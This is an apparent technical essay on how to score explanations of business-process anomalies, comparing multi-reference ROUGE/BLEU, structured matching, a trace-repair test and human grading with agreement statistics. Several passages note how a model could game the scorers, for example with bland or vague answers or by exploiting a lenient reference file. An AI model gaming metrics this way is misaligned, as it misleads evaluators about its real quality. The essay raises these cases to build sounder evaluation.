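The gain for DABL might be small. Suppose that the six kinds of anomaly are equally common and that every activity has a three-word name sharing no words with the others. Suppose also that half of the early and late anomalies have a mirror statement, and that DABL chooses it in half of those cases. One explanation in 12 would then be a mirror statement. It would score 0.63 against the single reference, since 10 of its 16 word pairs match, and 1 if both statements were references. The average would rise by about 3 points, or about 6 if every early and late anomaly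 had a mirror statement. On these assumptions, most of DABL's 26-point shortfall has another cause, such as mistakes or explanations from a different template.

### How much extra references help

Most studies of extra references test whether they make scores agree better with human ratings. Lin did this for summaries, with up to four human-written references, and Gupta and colleagues did it for dialogue, with the original reply and four new ones. Oh and colleagues added 20 paraphrases to each reference for 3,164 computer-written quiz questions that people had marked as acceptable or not.

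In translation, Tang and colleagues tested their rewritten references on Chinese sentences translated into English. Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, studied English news translated into Czech, with four human translations of different quality. *Towards Multiple References Era* (2023) used news summaries to test references written by language models.

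| Study | Task | Measure | Correlation with one reference | Correlation with several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | 100-word summaries of several documents | ROUGE-2 | 0.69 | 0.79 (4 references) |
| Lin | Ten-word summaries | ROUGE-2 | 0.75 | 0.76 (4) |
| Lin | Ten-word summaries | ROUGE-L | 0.97 | 0.96 (4) |
| Gupta and colleagues | Dialogue | ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.22 (5) |
| Oh and colleagues | Quiz questions | ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.38 (21) |
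| *Towards Multiple References Era* | Relevance of summaries | ROUGE-2 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Tang and colleagues | Chinese to English | BLEU | 0.15 | 0.19 (11) |
| Zouhar and Bojar | English to Czech | BLEU | 0.11 | 0.13 (4) |

The rows aren't comparable because Lin correlated the average scores of whole systems, while the others correlated the scores of individual answers, and they used different correlation coefficients. Within a row, extra references usually help, but the scores for individual answers remain a poor guide to quality.

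Lin attributes the lack of gain from extra references on ten-word summaries to the large sample of 624 summaries per system. This makes sense for rankings, because a single reference can rank systems correctly even if it scores many individual summaries unfairly. DABL's explanations are about as short and its main test set is far larger, so extra references might hardly change a ranking of similar models. They would matter more for judging whether a particular explanation is right.

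Dialogue shows the largest gain in the table, probably because good replies can differ completely in content. In Gupta and colleagues' test, human replies averaged a ROUGE-L of 0.17 with a single reference, while three of the four systems scored higher, at 0.18 to 0.21. With several references, human replies scored 0.35 and the best system 0.30. In one conversation, a restaurant customer asked for the bill, and the reference reply was "ok, how was everything?" One system replied that it would fetch the bill. People gave this reply the top rating, but its BLEU-2 was only 0.03, which rose to 0.33 with the extra references.

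Paraphrases helped in the same way with quiz questions. In one case, the reference asked what it means if energy is sustainable, while the computer asked for the definition of sustainable energy. The computer's question had a ROUGE-L of 0.27 with that single reference and 1 with the paraphrases, because one of them was identical to it. On average, ROUGE-L rose by 0.12 for questions that people had accepted, but also by 0.08 for those they had rejected. BLEU-4, which requires longer matches, separated the two groups better, with gains of 0.23 and 0.04.

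Extra references can also correct a pass mark that is too strict. In *LLM-Based Multi-Reference Evaluation for Efficient and Robust Assessment of Phrase Break Annotations* (2026), the task was to mark where a speaker pauses in a sentence. Scoring against one reference accepted too few good answers. With several references generated by a language model, the average gap between automatic and human acceptance rates fell to about 7 per cent in one setting.

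### How many references, and how good

The gains from adding references shrink quickly. In Gupta and colleagues' study, the correlation rose steeply up to three to five references and levelled off at about eight. For quiz questions it levelled off at about five, and Zouhar and Bojar found little gain beyond seven. Tang and colleagues found that word-overlap measures kept improving for longer, but suggest that more than 20 references probably aren't worth adding. *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (2026) tested much larger sets and found that 40 references per question were enough to rank 19 models almost exactly as the full pool did, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 1.00. The test doesn't show whether the full pool ranked the models correctly.

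For process anomalies, these averages are a poor guide because the number of valid accounts depends on the trace. Gupta and colleagues similarly suggest that, in dialogue, a question such as "What did you do yesterday?" should get more references than "Would you like to dance?" because it has more good replies.

Better references aren't always more useful. Zouhar and Bojar compared four sets of reference translations, which came from ordinary agencies, a high-quality agency and academic specialists in translation. The specialists' versions were the best translations, but scores based on the high-quality agency's versions agreed better with human ratings (an average correlation of 0.154 against 0.147 over six measures). The specialists had often restructured the sentences, so the computer's more literal translations matched theirs less. Using all four references together gave a correlation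 of 0.166. For small budgets, they advise buying better references for some sentences before buying a second reference for every sentence. Their data covered one language pair and were too few to test rankings of whole systems.

Freitag and colleagues found that adding references of the same style helps little. They compared 22 systems that translated English news into German, and measured how well BLEU's ranking agreed with a human ranking. The agreement was 0.72 with the original reference, 0.76 with a new translation, and 0.75 with both. A single reference that linguists had paraphrased as much as possible gave 0.79. Among the seven systems people rated highest, the best one came sixth by BLEU with the original reference and first with the paraphrased one.

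The paraphrased reference worked better because it gave less credit for stock phrases. With the ordinary reference, one leading system's most frequent four-part match was the German for ", he said.", which occurred 28 times. With the paraphrased reference, the most frequent matches were names and facts, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia". DABL's templates are stock phrases too, but paraphrasing the reference wouldn't work for them. Little except the activity names would still match, and those alone don't show whether an activity came too early or too late.

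The rule for combining scores also matters. In Tang and colleagues' Chinese-to-English test, using the best match gave a mean gain of 2.9 points across six measures, while using the average gave a loss of 1.1, probably because poor paraphrases lower the average. With Zouhar and Bojar's human translations, the two rules gave almost equal results (0.166 for the average and 0.165 for the best match).

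Averaging scores over the references can give more stable system rankings than taking the best match. *References Matter* (2025) drew random sets of human summaries, ranked the same systems with each set, and measured how well the rankings agreed. On SummEval, a collection of 100 news articles with 11 human summaries each, ROUGE with one reference often ranked the systems differently between draws. Under best match, ROUGE needed five to ten references to be as stable as BERTScore was with one. Under the average rule, ROUGE-L was more stable than BERTScore once it had more than three references. But a stable ranking can still be wrong, and the average would penalise a model that consistently prefers the rarer of two correct explanations.

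### When extra references mislead

In the seventh Dialog System Technology Challenge, a competition for conversation software, extra references raised the score of an uninformative answer. Yoshino, Hori and colleagues (2019) report in *Dialog System Technology Challenge 7* that teams built systems to continue Reddit discussions about a web page. The organisers had five human replies for each of 2,208 test conversations. They also entered a program that always answered "I don't know what you mean."

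With all five references, the program that always gave the same answer had a BLEU score of 2.87 per cent, while the submitted systems scored between 1.01 and 1.83 per cent. Only human replies scored higher. Human judges, however, rated the constant answer below the best system, giving it 2.60 out of 5 for relevance and 2.32 for interest, compared with 2.99 and 2.87.

BLEU measures precision, so a short reply can score well if all its phrases occur somewhere in the references. When the references are five human replies, one of them often says something like "I don't know", and a bland answer can score well by matching that one alone. With one reference, almost all the systems beat the constant answer, so the organisers went back to single-reference BLEU. NIST, a variant of BLEU that gives common phrases less credit, didn't have this problem even with five references.

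A model could exploit a reference file for process anomalies in the same way. Suppose the scorer accepts "should not be executed", DABL's diagnosis of the premature trip, as an explanation of every early and late anomaly. A model could then get full marks by naming the misplaced activity and advising the clerk to drop it, without working out where the activity belongs. The file should therefore contain only explanations as complete as the scorer requires.

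Wrong references are dangerous under best match because a candidate needs to match only one reference. If 7 per cent of paraphrases change the meaning, a set of 20 contains 1.4 wrong ones on average. Tang and colleagues found that removing the paraphrases GPT-3.5 had rejected barely changed the correlations, but their task was translation, where a slightly wrong reference rarely matches a system's particular mistake. In the process templates, a paraphrase that swaps "before" and "after" would be identical to a false explanation that a model might well produce.

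More references also helped less when the answers were good. In *References Matter*, three students rated summaries of 48 texts of 12 kinds, some written by people and some by four language models from 2024. The language models mostly got higher ratings. ROUGE scores had little or no correlation with the ratings, and adding references had no effect or made the correlation slightly worse. If the answers are better than the references, similarity to the references no longer measures quality. A current chatbot's explanation of an anomaly could likewise be more useful than any template sentence.

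Extra references can help even when the grader is a language model. *MORQA* (2025) tested such graders on answers to medical questions. Using more than one expert reference instead of a single one generally raised the graders' correlation with human ratings by 5 to 10 percentage points. The gain was inconsistent on DermaVQA, one of the question sets, possibly because its references could contain several different answers.

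### Comparing scores from different sets of references

A multi-reference score can be compared with another score only if both use the same references and the same rule. Under best match, adding a reference can raise a score but never lower it. Under the average rule, adding a reference can lower it. For example, the score of the original statement about 'Procure' fell from 1 to 0.85 when the mirror statement was added as a reference.

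Using a different reference can change a score by much more than the difference between systems. In Freitag and colleagues' study, the same translations from the seven best systems had BLEU scores of 42 to 46 with the original reference and 13 to 15 with the paraphrased one. In an example from Zouhar and Bojar, one Czech translation of a headline has a BLEU score of 10 to 100, depending on which of 13 good references the program uses.

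If Guan and colleagues rescored DABL with every valid statement on file and got a ROUGE-2 of 80, the rise from 74 would therefore not show that the model had improved. A later model's score would be comparable with DABL's only after the researchers had rescored DABL's old explanations with the new file, which requires them to publish both. Within one test, best match also gives questions with more references more chances of a high score, as in Krishnappa and colleagues' Reddit data, where some questions have more replies than others.

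The random floor changes too, so the scorer has to recompute it with the same references and rule. With three-word activity names, a sentence in the late template that names two wrong activities scores 0.38 against a reference in the early template. If the references also include the mirror statement, the same sentence scores 0.56.

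## Checking the stated cause instead of the wording

Extra references raise the scores of correct explanations but don't lower the scores of false ones. A scorer can avoid this problem by checking the claim instead of the wording. DABL's sentence about the equipment makes three claims: which activity is at fault, what kind of fault it is, and where the activity belongs.

A program can check these claims in two ways. Structured matching compares them with a list of valid causes. The repair test corrects the trace according to the explanation and checks whether the process model allows the corrected trace.

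### Structured matching

A few text patterns can extract the anomaly type and the activities from DABL's templates. In Guan and colleagues' example, the process should run A, B, C, D, E, but the trace runs A, B, E, C, D. The list of valid causes has two entries. Either E is too early and belongs after D, or C and D are too late and belong before E. An explanation that matches either entry is correct. "B is too early and belongs after A" matches neither and fails, although its ROUGE-2 is 0.75. The order of names within an entry doesn't matter, so swapping the two sides of an exclusion doesn't change the result.

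Grohs and colleagues used structured matching when they re-tested DABL. They sort faults into inserted, skipped, repeated, replaced and swapped activities. They record a swap as two groups of activities that ran in the wrong order, with neither marked as the misplaced one, so "E is too early" and "C and D are too late" become the same entry. An explanation that names two of three skipped activities counts as two thirds of a correct answer and one third of a miss. A swap can also be described as an activity missing in one place and extra in another, so they give credit for that description too.

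The table shows DABL's F1 for each kind of fault on three sets of test traces. The first comes from 1,559 public process models, the second from 396 models in a private collection, and the third is a purchasing log with 18 faulty traces that researchers wrote by hand.

| Kind of fault | Public models | Private models | Purchasing log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Skipped | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
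| Repeated | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Swapped | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.53 |

DABL looks much worse on these figures than on ROUGE-2, where it scores 74 per cent, but part of the gap comes from the test. The faulty traces from the public models contain 1.4 faults on average, and DABL explains one at a time. If each trace went through DABL once, its recall could not exceed about 0.7. But this limit can't explain a recall of 0.02 on skips or a precision of 0.28 on swaps. Some of the public models were probably also in DABL's training data, which should have helped it.

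Grohs and colleagues appear to accept an explanation that names a different kind of fault, but not one that names a different activity. In the earlier example, where an insurer must either phone or write to a customer, an explanation that the letter is missing would be marked wrong if the generator had removed the call. Checking explanations against a complete list of valid causes would fix this.

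### Rules instead of sentences

xSemAD, the system by Busch et al., avoids the parsing problem because its output is already structured. It reads the activity names in a log and generates rules of 11 kinds that the process should obey. A program then finds the traces that violate them. For the equipment trace, the violated rule would be that 'Procure work equipment' may occur only after 'Select necessary work equipment'. This one rule covers both correct explanations.

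Busch et al. scored the rules rather than the anomalies they detect, reasoning that detection depends directly on the quality of the rules. They derived the correct rules from process models and calculated precision, recall and F1 for each kind of rule. They repeated the test on 355 models whose activity names didn't occur in the training data. The table gives the F1 for five of the 11 kinds.

| Kind of rule | Meaning | All test models | Unseen activity names |
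|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | The process starts with *a* | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Precedence | *b* occurs only after *a* | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Response | If *a* occurs, *b* follows later | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Exclusive choice | Either *a* or *b* occurs, but not both | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Co-existence | Both *a* and *b* occur | 0.60 | 0.47 |

The best older method, which derives its rules from the order of events in the log, scored only 0.20 for precedence across all test models, though it beat xSemAD on initiation with 0.76. The drop on unseen names matters for DABL too, because Guan and colleagues tested it on unseen processes but don't report whether the activity names were also new.

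A violated rule helps a clerk less than a sentence explaining the anomaly, because the rule doesn't identify which activity to move. One misplaced activity can also break several rules. In the loan trace, sending the acceptance pack first violates a precedence rule for each of the four activities that should come before it. A single wrong rule can also cause many false alarms. Grohs and colleagues give this as the reason for xSemAD's low F1 in their test (0.23 for inserted and 0.20 for skipped activities on the public models).

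Busch et al. also ran xSemAD on a real log of travel expenses, which has no list of correct rules, and judged the output by reading it. They interpret two of the rules as confirming that a supervisor must approve a declaration before anyone requests payment. But by their definitions, one of the two printed rules requires the payment request to come first. A program that compared the two rules would have found the contradiction.

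### The repair test

The repair test undoes the change that an explanation describes and checks whether the process model allows the resulting trace, as it should if the explanation is correct. The test needs no list of causes. It follows from the way Guan and colleagues made their data, because each anomaly in their test sets is a normal trace with one change and the process model is available. No published study appears to have used the test to score explanations of process anomalies.

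The program turns each kind of explanation into an edit:

| Explanation | Edit to the trace |
|---|---|
| X is skipped before Y | Add X directly before Y |
| X should not be executed | Delete X |
| X is reworked after Y | Delete the repeat of X that follows Y |
| X is too early and belongs after Y | Move X to the place directly after Y |
| X is too late and belongs before Y | Move X to the place directly before Y |
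| X and Y exclude each other | Delete X or delete Y |

The program then looks up the edited trace in the list of normal traces, which Guan and colleagues had already generated to filter out harmless changes. Every stored reference should pass, so a scorer can find mistakes in the program by looking for references that fail.

For the trace A, B, E, C, D, moving E after D gives A, B, C, D, E, which the model allows. Moving C and D directly after B gives the same result, so both explanations Guan and colleagues printed pass, including the one with the slip in its ending. An explanation that moves B after A fails because B is already there. In the equipment example, the two correct statements pass and the three false ones fail. ROUGE-2 with a single reference did no better than chance on the same five sentences.

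The program has to interpret the word "after". In DABL's early template, Y is always the activity directly before the correct position, so "after" should mean "directly after". On this reading, the claim that 'Send acceptance pack' belongs after 'Assess eligibility' is wrong, because the bank would still send the pack before preparing it. Under a looser reading, an explanation is correct if any position after Y repairs the trace. This suits free text better, but it also allows the claim that the pack belongs after the credit check, which is true but could still lead a clerk to send the pack too soon.

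An explanation that passes leads to an allowed trace but may still be far-fetched. In Bloemen and colleagues' example, the log records only that a system parsed a file. Deleting the parsing and adding "file not found" also produces an allowed trace. Limiting each explanation to one change of at most three activities, as in DABL's training data, excludes some far-fetched explanations.

Changing a trace until it fits a process model is an established way to clean logs. *Automated Discovery of Business Process Simulation Models from Event Logs* (2019) describes a program that aligns each faulty trace with the model, removes surplus events and adds missing ones with a duration of zero. The repair test differs in that the explanation determines the repair, not the program.

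In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a similar test to find out why a team of AI agents failed a task. A language model proposes which step went wrong, and a program changes the instruction or plan at that step and reruns the task from there. If the task then succeeds, the explanation was probably right. They adopted this method because several changes could repair the same failure, so naming one step as the correct answer was arbitrary. When they re-examined 29 cases from an earlier dataset, they considered the recorded answer uncertain in 14. GPT-5 agreed with the recorded step in 7 per cent of the uncertain cases and 53 per cent of the others.

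The agents in such a rerun may not carry out the change, and DoVer could confirm or refute only 30 to 60 per cent of the proposed explanations. The repair test avoids this problem because a program edits the trace exactly as described.

### Exclusions and traces with two faults

DABL's explanation of an exclusion names two sides but not which one is the mistake. In the loan trace with both a rejection and an acceptance pack, deleting the rejection leaves a normal acceptance, and deleting the two steps involving the pack leaves a normal rejection, so the test should accept either deletion.

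A stated exclusion can be false even if deleting one of its activities repairs the trace. In the shipping trace, the shipper contacts both an airline and a container port. 'Contact airlines' presumably doesn't exclude 'Prepare delivery note', but the claim that it does would pass because deleting 'Contact airlines' repairs the trace. The program should also check that no normal trace contains activities from both sides of the stated exclusion. This check needs an exception for loops, since a bank may refuse an application and later accept it if the customer reapplies in between.

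Sometimes a log contains other data that can show which repair is right. *Enhancing workflow-nets with data for trace completion* (2017) gives the example of a loan trace that has missing steps and could have followed several paths. The amount requested was over 30,000, which only the path for workers' loans allows.

If a process should run A, B, C, D, E, the trace A, X, B, E, C, D has two faults, an inserted X and a misplaced E. Correcting one still leaves the trace anomalous, so a correct explanation of either fault would fail. A scorer can instead measure whether the repair brings the trace closer to the process model, using an optimal alignment to count the fewest activities one must remove or add to make the trace fit.

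| Explanation | Trace after the repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, X, B, E, C, D | 3 |
| E is too early and belongs after D | A, X, B, C, D, E | 1 |
| C and D are too late and belong before E | A, X, B, C, D, E | 1 |
| X should not be executed | A, B, E, C, D | 2 |
| E should not be executed | A, X, B, C, D | 2 |
| B is too early and belongs after A | A, B, X, E, C, D | 3 |

The cost falls for every correct explanation and stays the same for the false one about B. However, it falls by 1 both for the complete explanation about X and for "E should not be executed", which is only half right because removing E leaves it missing from the trace. Counting the changes still needed distinguishes the two explanations. After X is removed, one more change repairs the trace, but after E is removed, the trace still needs two, as many as before.

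A cost of 3 is worse in a short trace than in a long one. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes a measure called fitness that accounts for this by dividing the cost by the worst possible cost and subtracting the result from 1. If the worst case is removing all six activities in the trace and adding all five in the process, moving E raises the fitness from 0.73 (1 − 3/11) to 0.91 (1 − 1/11).

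The cost can also miss partial progress. Suppose the trace is A, B, E, C, D and the explanation is that only D is too late and belongs before E. Moving D there gives A, B, D, E, C. The cost is 2 before and after, but naming D and not C would earn some credit under Grohs and colleagues' partial scoring, so it is useful to report both results.

### Explanations in free text

Before a chatbot's explanation can be checked, a program must convert it into a kind of fault and a list of activities. Norouzifar, Kourani and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models*, tested how well seven language models convert sentences into formal rules, a similar task. They wrote 31 process rules, each in three wordings. One sentence stated that a pending application must have an accepted offer beforehand.

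The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, found 98 per cent of the rules when given one sentence at a time and a few examples. Their precision was only 0.76 and 0.75, so about a quarter of the rules they produced were not the ones the researchers had intended. Given a whole paragraph, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.95. The weakest model, GPT-4.1 nano, had a recall of 0.62 on single sentences. Current models probably do better, but a scorer should still check a sample of the conversions by hand, since an invented rule could make a correct explanation fail.

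Some sentences can't be converted. Norouzifar and colleagues wrote 12 vague sentences to see whether the models would ask for clarification. One stated that the process has three outcomes that can't occur together, without naming them. Another concerned sending an offer by mail only, which isn't an activity in that log. The scorer should count explanations like these separately, as having no checkable claim, because if it leaves them out, a model can improve its result by being vague.

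The language model that does the conversion should get the explanation and the list of activity names, but not the process model. Otherwise it might work out the fault itself and turn a vague or wrong explanation into a correct claim. The scorer could also ask the chatbot to add its claim in a fixed format. The program would then have to check that the claim matches the prose, because the reader will rely on the prose.

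### Logs without a trusted process model

The repair test depends on an accurate process model. Guan and colleagues warn that some of the models they collected may allow traces that the real process doesn't. False explanations can pass under such a model. When a real log has no up-to-date model, software can derive one from the log, but the derived model may allow a fault that is common in the log.

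Experts can instead write down a few rules they are sure of, but an incomplete set accepts some wrong explanations. In the travel-permit log, a sensible rule is that a trip may start only after the director's final approval. DABL's explanation of one premature trip was that 'Start trip' belongs after that approval, and moving it there satisfies the rule. Its explanation of another was that 'Start trip' should not be executed. Deleting it also satisfies the rule, which applies only when 'Start trip' occurs. This explanation fails the check only if the experts also require a 'Start trip' before every 'End trip'.

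### Running programs and database queries

Researchers usually test computer-written programs by running them instead of comparing their text. Database queries are tested similarly. *SALUS* (2026) explains that comparing the text of a query with that of a stored query penalises correct queries that are written differently, so modern tests run both and compare the results.

Running the queries solves the wording problem, but some wrong answers still pass. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SpotIt*, point out that two different queries can return the same result by chance on one database. Their program searches for a database on which the results differ. When they applied it to ten systems on BIRD, a widely used test, the systems' measured accuracy fell by 11.3 to 14.2 per cent and their ranking changed substantially.

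The stored query was often the wrong one. One question asked for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal result on a blood test. The stored query and a generated one both returned 28 August 1989, but the stored query's condition mistakenly excluded only one of the two result codes it should have excluded. None of the ten systems had written a query equivalent to it. In other cases the question had two reasonable readings. *NL2SQLBench* (2026) therefore recommends checking each answer against several acceptable queries, so even running the queries doesn't remove the need for more than one reference.

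Tests of programs can also be too strict. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, a model tries to fix faults in real software, and its fixes are then tested. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that, among the audited problems that models often failed, at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, are broken. Some tests require details that the task never mentioned, while others check so little that incomplete fixes pass. A process model that forbids legitimate variations or allows too much variation would cause the same errors in the repair test.

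### Embedding and entailment measures

Without a process model, a scorer might use measures that compare meanings. Embedding-based measures such as BERTScore score "bought" and "procured" as similar, so they penalise paraphrases less than ROUGE does. But they can miss a single word that reverses the claim, such as "late" in place of "early", because the two words occur in similar contexts and so tend to have similar embeddings.

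In the equipment example, the false statement that 'Procure' is too late and belongs before 'Select' contains exactly the same words as the correct statement that 'Select' is too late and belongs before 'Procure'. A measure that ignored word order would give both the same score. BERTScore partly accounts for order, because its embeddings depend on the surrounding words, but it still gives credit for every matching word.

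Entailment models classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They are better suited to spotting that "early" and "late" conflict, and they could recognise that "'Procure' belongs after 'Select'" means the same as "'Select' belongs before 'Procure'". They can't tell that "C and D are too late" is as good an explanation as "E is too early", because neither sentence implies the other without the trace. *TSQueryBench* (Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection about explanations of numerical data, that similarity measures can't verify the numbers and entailment models need a reference statement.

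### Explanations that pass but help nobody

An explanation can pass every check and still be of little use. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, tested explanations of abnormal sensor readings. Conventional software first decided whether the process had changed, the instrument was faulty or the data had been corrupted in transit. A language model then explained the decision to an operator. A program accepted the explanation only if it met six rules, including that it name the cause the software had chosen and use only numbers from the evidence.

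The program accepted 1,296 of 1,300 explanations, and the other four failed only because of a missing bracket. But the smallest model quoted a measurement in 14 per cent of its explanations, compared with 65 per cent for the largest. Klymenko rated 50 accepted explanations by hand and found four that misrepresented the evidence, for example by describing growing noise as a constant error. Eight of the ten rated explanations from the smallest model only restated the definition of the cause. The software's decision was wrong in 26 of the 260 incidents, and the accepted explanations repeated the mistake, as the rules required.

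Programs that pass their tests can have the same problem. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that software maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests and would have rejected many of them.

The explanation that four activities in the loan trace came too late would pass the repair test, but a clerk would find it easier to read that the bank sent the pack too soon. The test can't measure this difference in readability, and Klymenko didn't ask any operators whether the explanations helped them.

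## Having people judge the explanations

The repair test can't show whether a clerk would understand an explanation, and it needs an accurate process model. People can judge clarity and don't need a formal model, but their time is expensive, they disagree with each other, and fluent wording can mislead them.

### Who judges and what they see

Trained annotators can grade explanations of simulated anomalies, because the process model shows them which order is right. For real logs, the graders have to be people who know the process. In the log of road traffic fines, DABL flagged a trace with two payments before the authorities sent the fine and a third after they added a penalty. Its explanation was that the two early payments belong after 'Add penalty', and Guan and colleagues list the trace among the irregularities it found. An annotator with only the trace might accept that explanation,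 but somebody who handles fines would probably reject it, because a driver who pays promptly normally avoids the penalty.

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models*, trained language models to suggest causes and remedies for failures in Microsoft's cloud services. They had the engineers who resolved the failures grade the suggestions, arguing that even experts struggle to judge an incident they did not handle. They chose 50 incidents from the previous two months, and 25 of the engineers responded. Some engineers could no longer remember the incident clearly.

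If there is no process model, the judge needs a written list of rules instead. The scorer should hide each system's name and ROUGE score from the judge, and shuffle the explanations from different systems.

It is harder to decide whether to show judges the reference. Showing it saves time and helps judges who don't know the process, but they may then reject valid alternatives. In *How well can a large language model explain business processes* (Fahland, Fournier and colleagues, 2024), people rated GPT-4's explanations of delays in pizza delivery, parking fines and loan approval. They all first read a correct explanation by the researchers and rated GPT-4's against it. Since everyone saw the reference, the study can't show how much it shifted the ratings.

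A scorer can measure the shift by having judges grade each explanation without the reference, then with it, and keeping both grades. If many mirror statements change from "correct" to "wrong", the reference is misleading the judges. Showing judges every known valid explanation instead of just one should reduce the effect.

### Correctness, completeness and usefulness

A single overall grade can hide the difference between a complete answer and a correct one. In *Explanatory Capabilities of Large Language Models in Prescriptive Process Monitoring*, Kubrak, Botchorishvili and colleagues tested a chatbot that explains recommendations for running business processes. Twelve process analysts asked it their own questions, and two of the researchers graded the answers. They rated 94 per cent of the answers complete but only 75 per cent correct, so at least 19 per cent were complete but wrong. Some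 errors arose because the chatbot skipped a database query or misread the result.

For process anomalies, the judge can answer three questions:

- Is everything in the explanation true of this trace and this process?
- Does it cover the whole fault, including where a misplaced activity belongs?
- Would it help the person who has to act on it?

One trace in the travel-permit log shows why the answers can differ. The trip starts and ends before the traveller requests a permit. A supervisor approves the permit and the travel declaration, a later entry rejects the permit, and the university pays anyway. DABL explains that the rejection rules out the payment and the approval of the declaration. This is correct, and an auditor looking for improper payments would find it useful. But it leaves out the premature trip, so it is incomplete if the judge must consider the whole trace. The scorer must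 decide beforehand whether one correctly explained fault is enough.

An explanation can be useful without being correct. One engineer in Ahmed and colleagues' study said that a wrong suggestion can still point towards the real cause, while another worried that it would prolong the investigation. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) grade explanations of software failures using separate yes-or-no criteria for the correct cause and for usable next steps.

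Fahland and colleagues measured fidelity (how faithful an explanation is to what it explains) separately from interpretability (how easy it is to understand). When GPT-4 also received data on which activities delay others, the fidelity of its parking-fine explanation rose from 3.23 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but its interpretability fell from 3.63 to 2.56. Only the fall was statistically significant before adjustment for participants' trust and curiosity.

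The wording of the questions needs testing too. Fahland and colleagues wrote 40 statements about eight qualities, and 15 people matched them to the qualities over three rounds. The researchers reworded unclear statements and kept 24. Even then, people put the comprehensibility statements in the right group only 47 per cent of the time, often mistaking them for statements about clarity.

Asking judges whether an explanation fits what they expected is also risky, because a judge who is wrong about the process would prefer a false explanation. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhanced Process Model Comprehension* (2024), which reports interviews with six process experts, includes this fit among the qualities of an explanation.

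### Yes-or-no grades, scales and side-by-side choices

Yes-or-no grades give the share of correct explanations directly. They work badly for half-right answers, such as DABL's advice to delete a premature 'Start trip', so the scorer may want to add a "partly correct" grade, with a written rule that everyone should apply. Lauer, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models*, criticise an earlier tool for checking process models because its users set their own thresholds, which makes their assessments impossible to compare.

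A rating scale can record how correct an explanation is, but an average rating, like an average ROUGE score, is hard to interpret because very different sets of scores can produce it. Ahmed and colleagues' engineers graded the correctness of each suggestion from 1 to 5, and the best model averaged 2.88 for root causes. That average could come from 47 per cent fives and 53 per cent ones, or from nearly all threes.

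In a side-by-side comparison, the judge reads two explanations of the same trace and picks the better one. This can show small differences in clarity that two separate grades would not show. The form should include "both wrong" and "equally good", since the judge may otherwise have to pick a winner when neither explanation is better. The scorer should also vary which explanation comes first. Comparing every pair of five systems takes ten choices per trace, while grading each system separately takes five grades.

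For process explanations, yes-or-no grades suit correctness and completeness. Side-by-side choices suit usefulness, provided that both explanations are correct.

### Measuring agreement

At least two people should grade part of the sample independently. In the table, Grader A and Grader B each mark two invented sets of 100 explanations.

| | Set with many wrong explanations | Set with few wrong explanations |
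|---|---|---|
| Both mark it correct | 70 | 83 |
| Only Grader A marks it correct | 10 | 8 |
| Only Grader B marks it correct | 5 | 7 |
| Both mark it wrong | 15 | 2 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 65% | 83% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.57 | 0.13 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

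In the set with many wrong explanations, Grader A accepts 80 per cent and Grader B accepts 75 per cent. If they graded at random at these rates, they would both accept 60 per cent (0.80 × 0.75) and both reject 5 per cent (0.20 × 0.25), so chance agreement is 65 per cent. They actually agree on 85 per cent, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.57.

Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement:

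alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The same set has 200 grades, 155 "correct" and 45 "wrong". Two grades drawn at random from these differ with probability 2 × 155 × 45 / (200 × 199), or 0.35, so alpha is 1 − 0.15 / 0.35, or 0.57. Unlike kappa, alpha also works with more than two graders, with missing grades, and with scales, where it can treat 2 against 6 as a bigger disagreement than 5 against 6.

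Both statistics fall to 0.13 in the other set, although raw agreement is still 85 per cent. Nearly all the explanations in that set are correct, so two people who accepted almost everything without reading it would agree about as often. The set contains too few wrong explanations to show whether the graders can spot one, so the low kappa doesn't prove that they are bad.

Kubrak and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.47 to 0.50 for the chatbot's answers after several rounds of grading, well below the 0.799 for factual answers in *The Illusion of Progress*. If both graders accept 94 per cent of the answers, the rate for completeness, a kappa of 0.5 corresponds to about 94 per cent raw agreement. If they accept 75 per cent, the rate for correctness, it corresponds to about 81 per cent. Kappa is therefore best reported with raw agreement and the share of accepted answers.

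### What low agreement means

When a fault has several valid explanations, careful judges can still agree if they decide separately whether each one is acceptable. If they instead have to choose between "E is too early" and "C and D are too late", they may split evenly, and kappa would then be near 0 although nobody made a mistake.

Judges may disagree about whether an explanation is correct because some of them are careless. The scorer can check for this by mixing in bad answers, as Gupta and colleagues did, and by giving each judge a few explanations twice.

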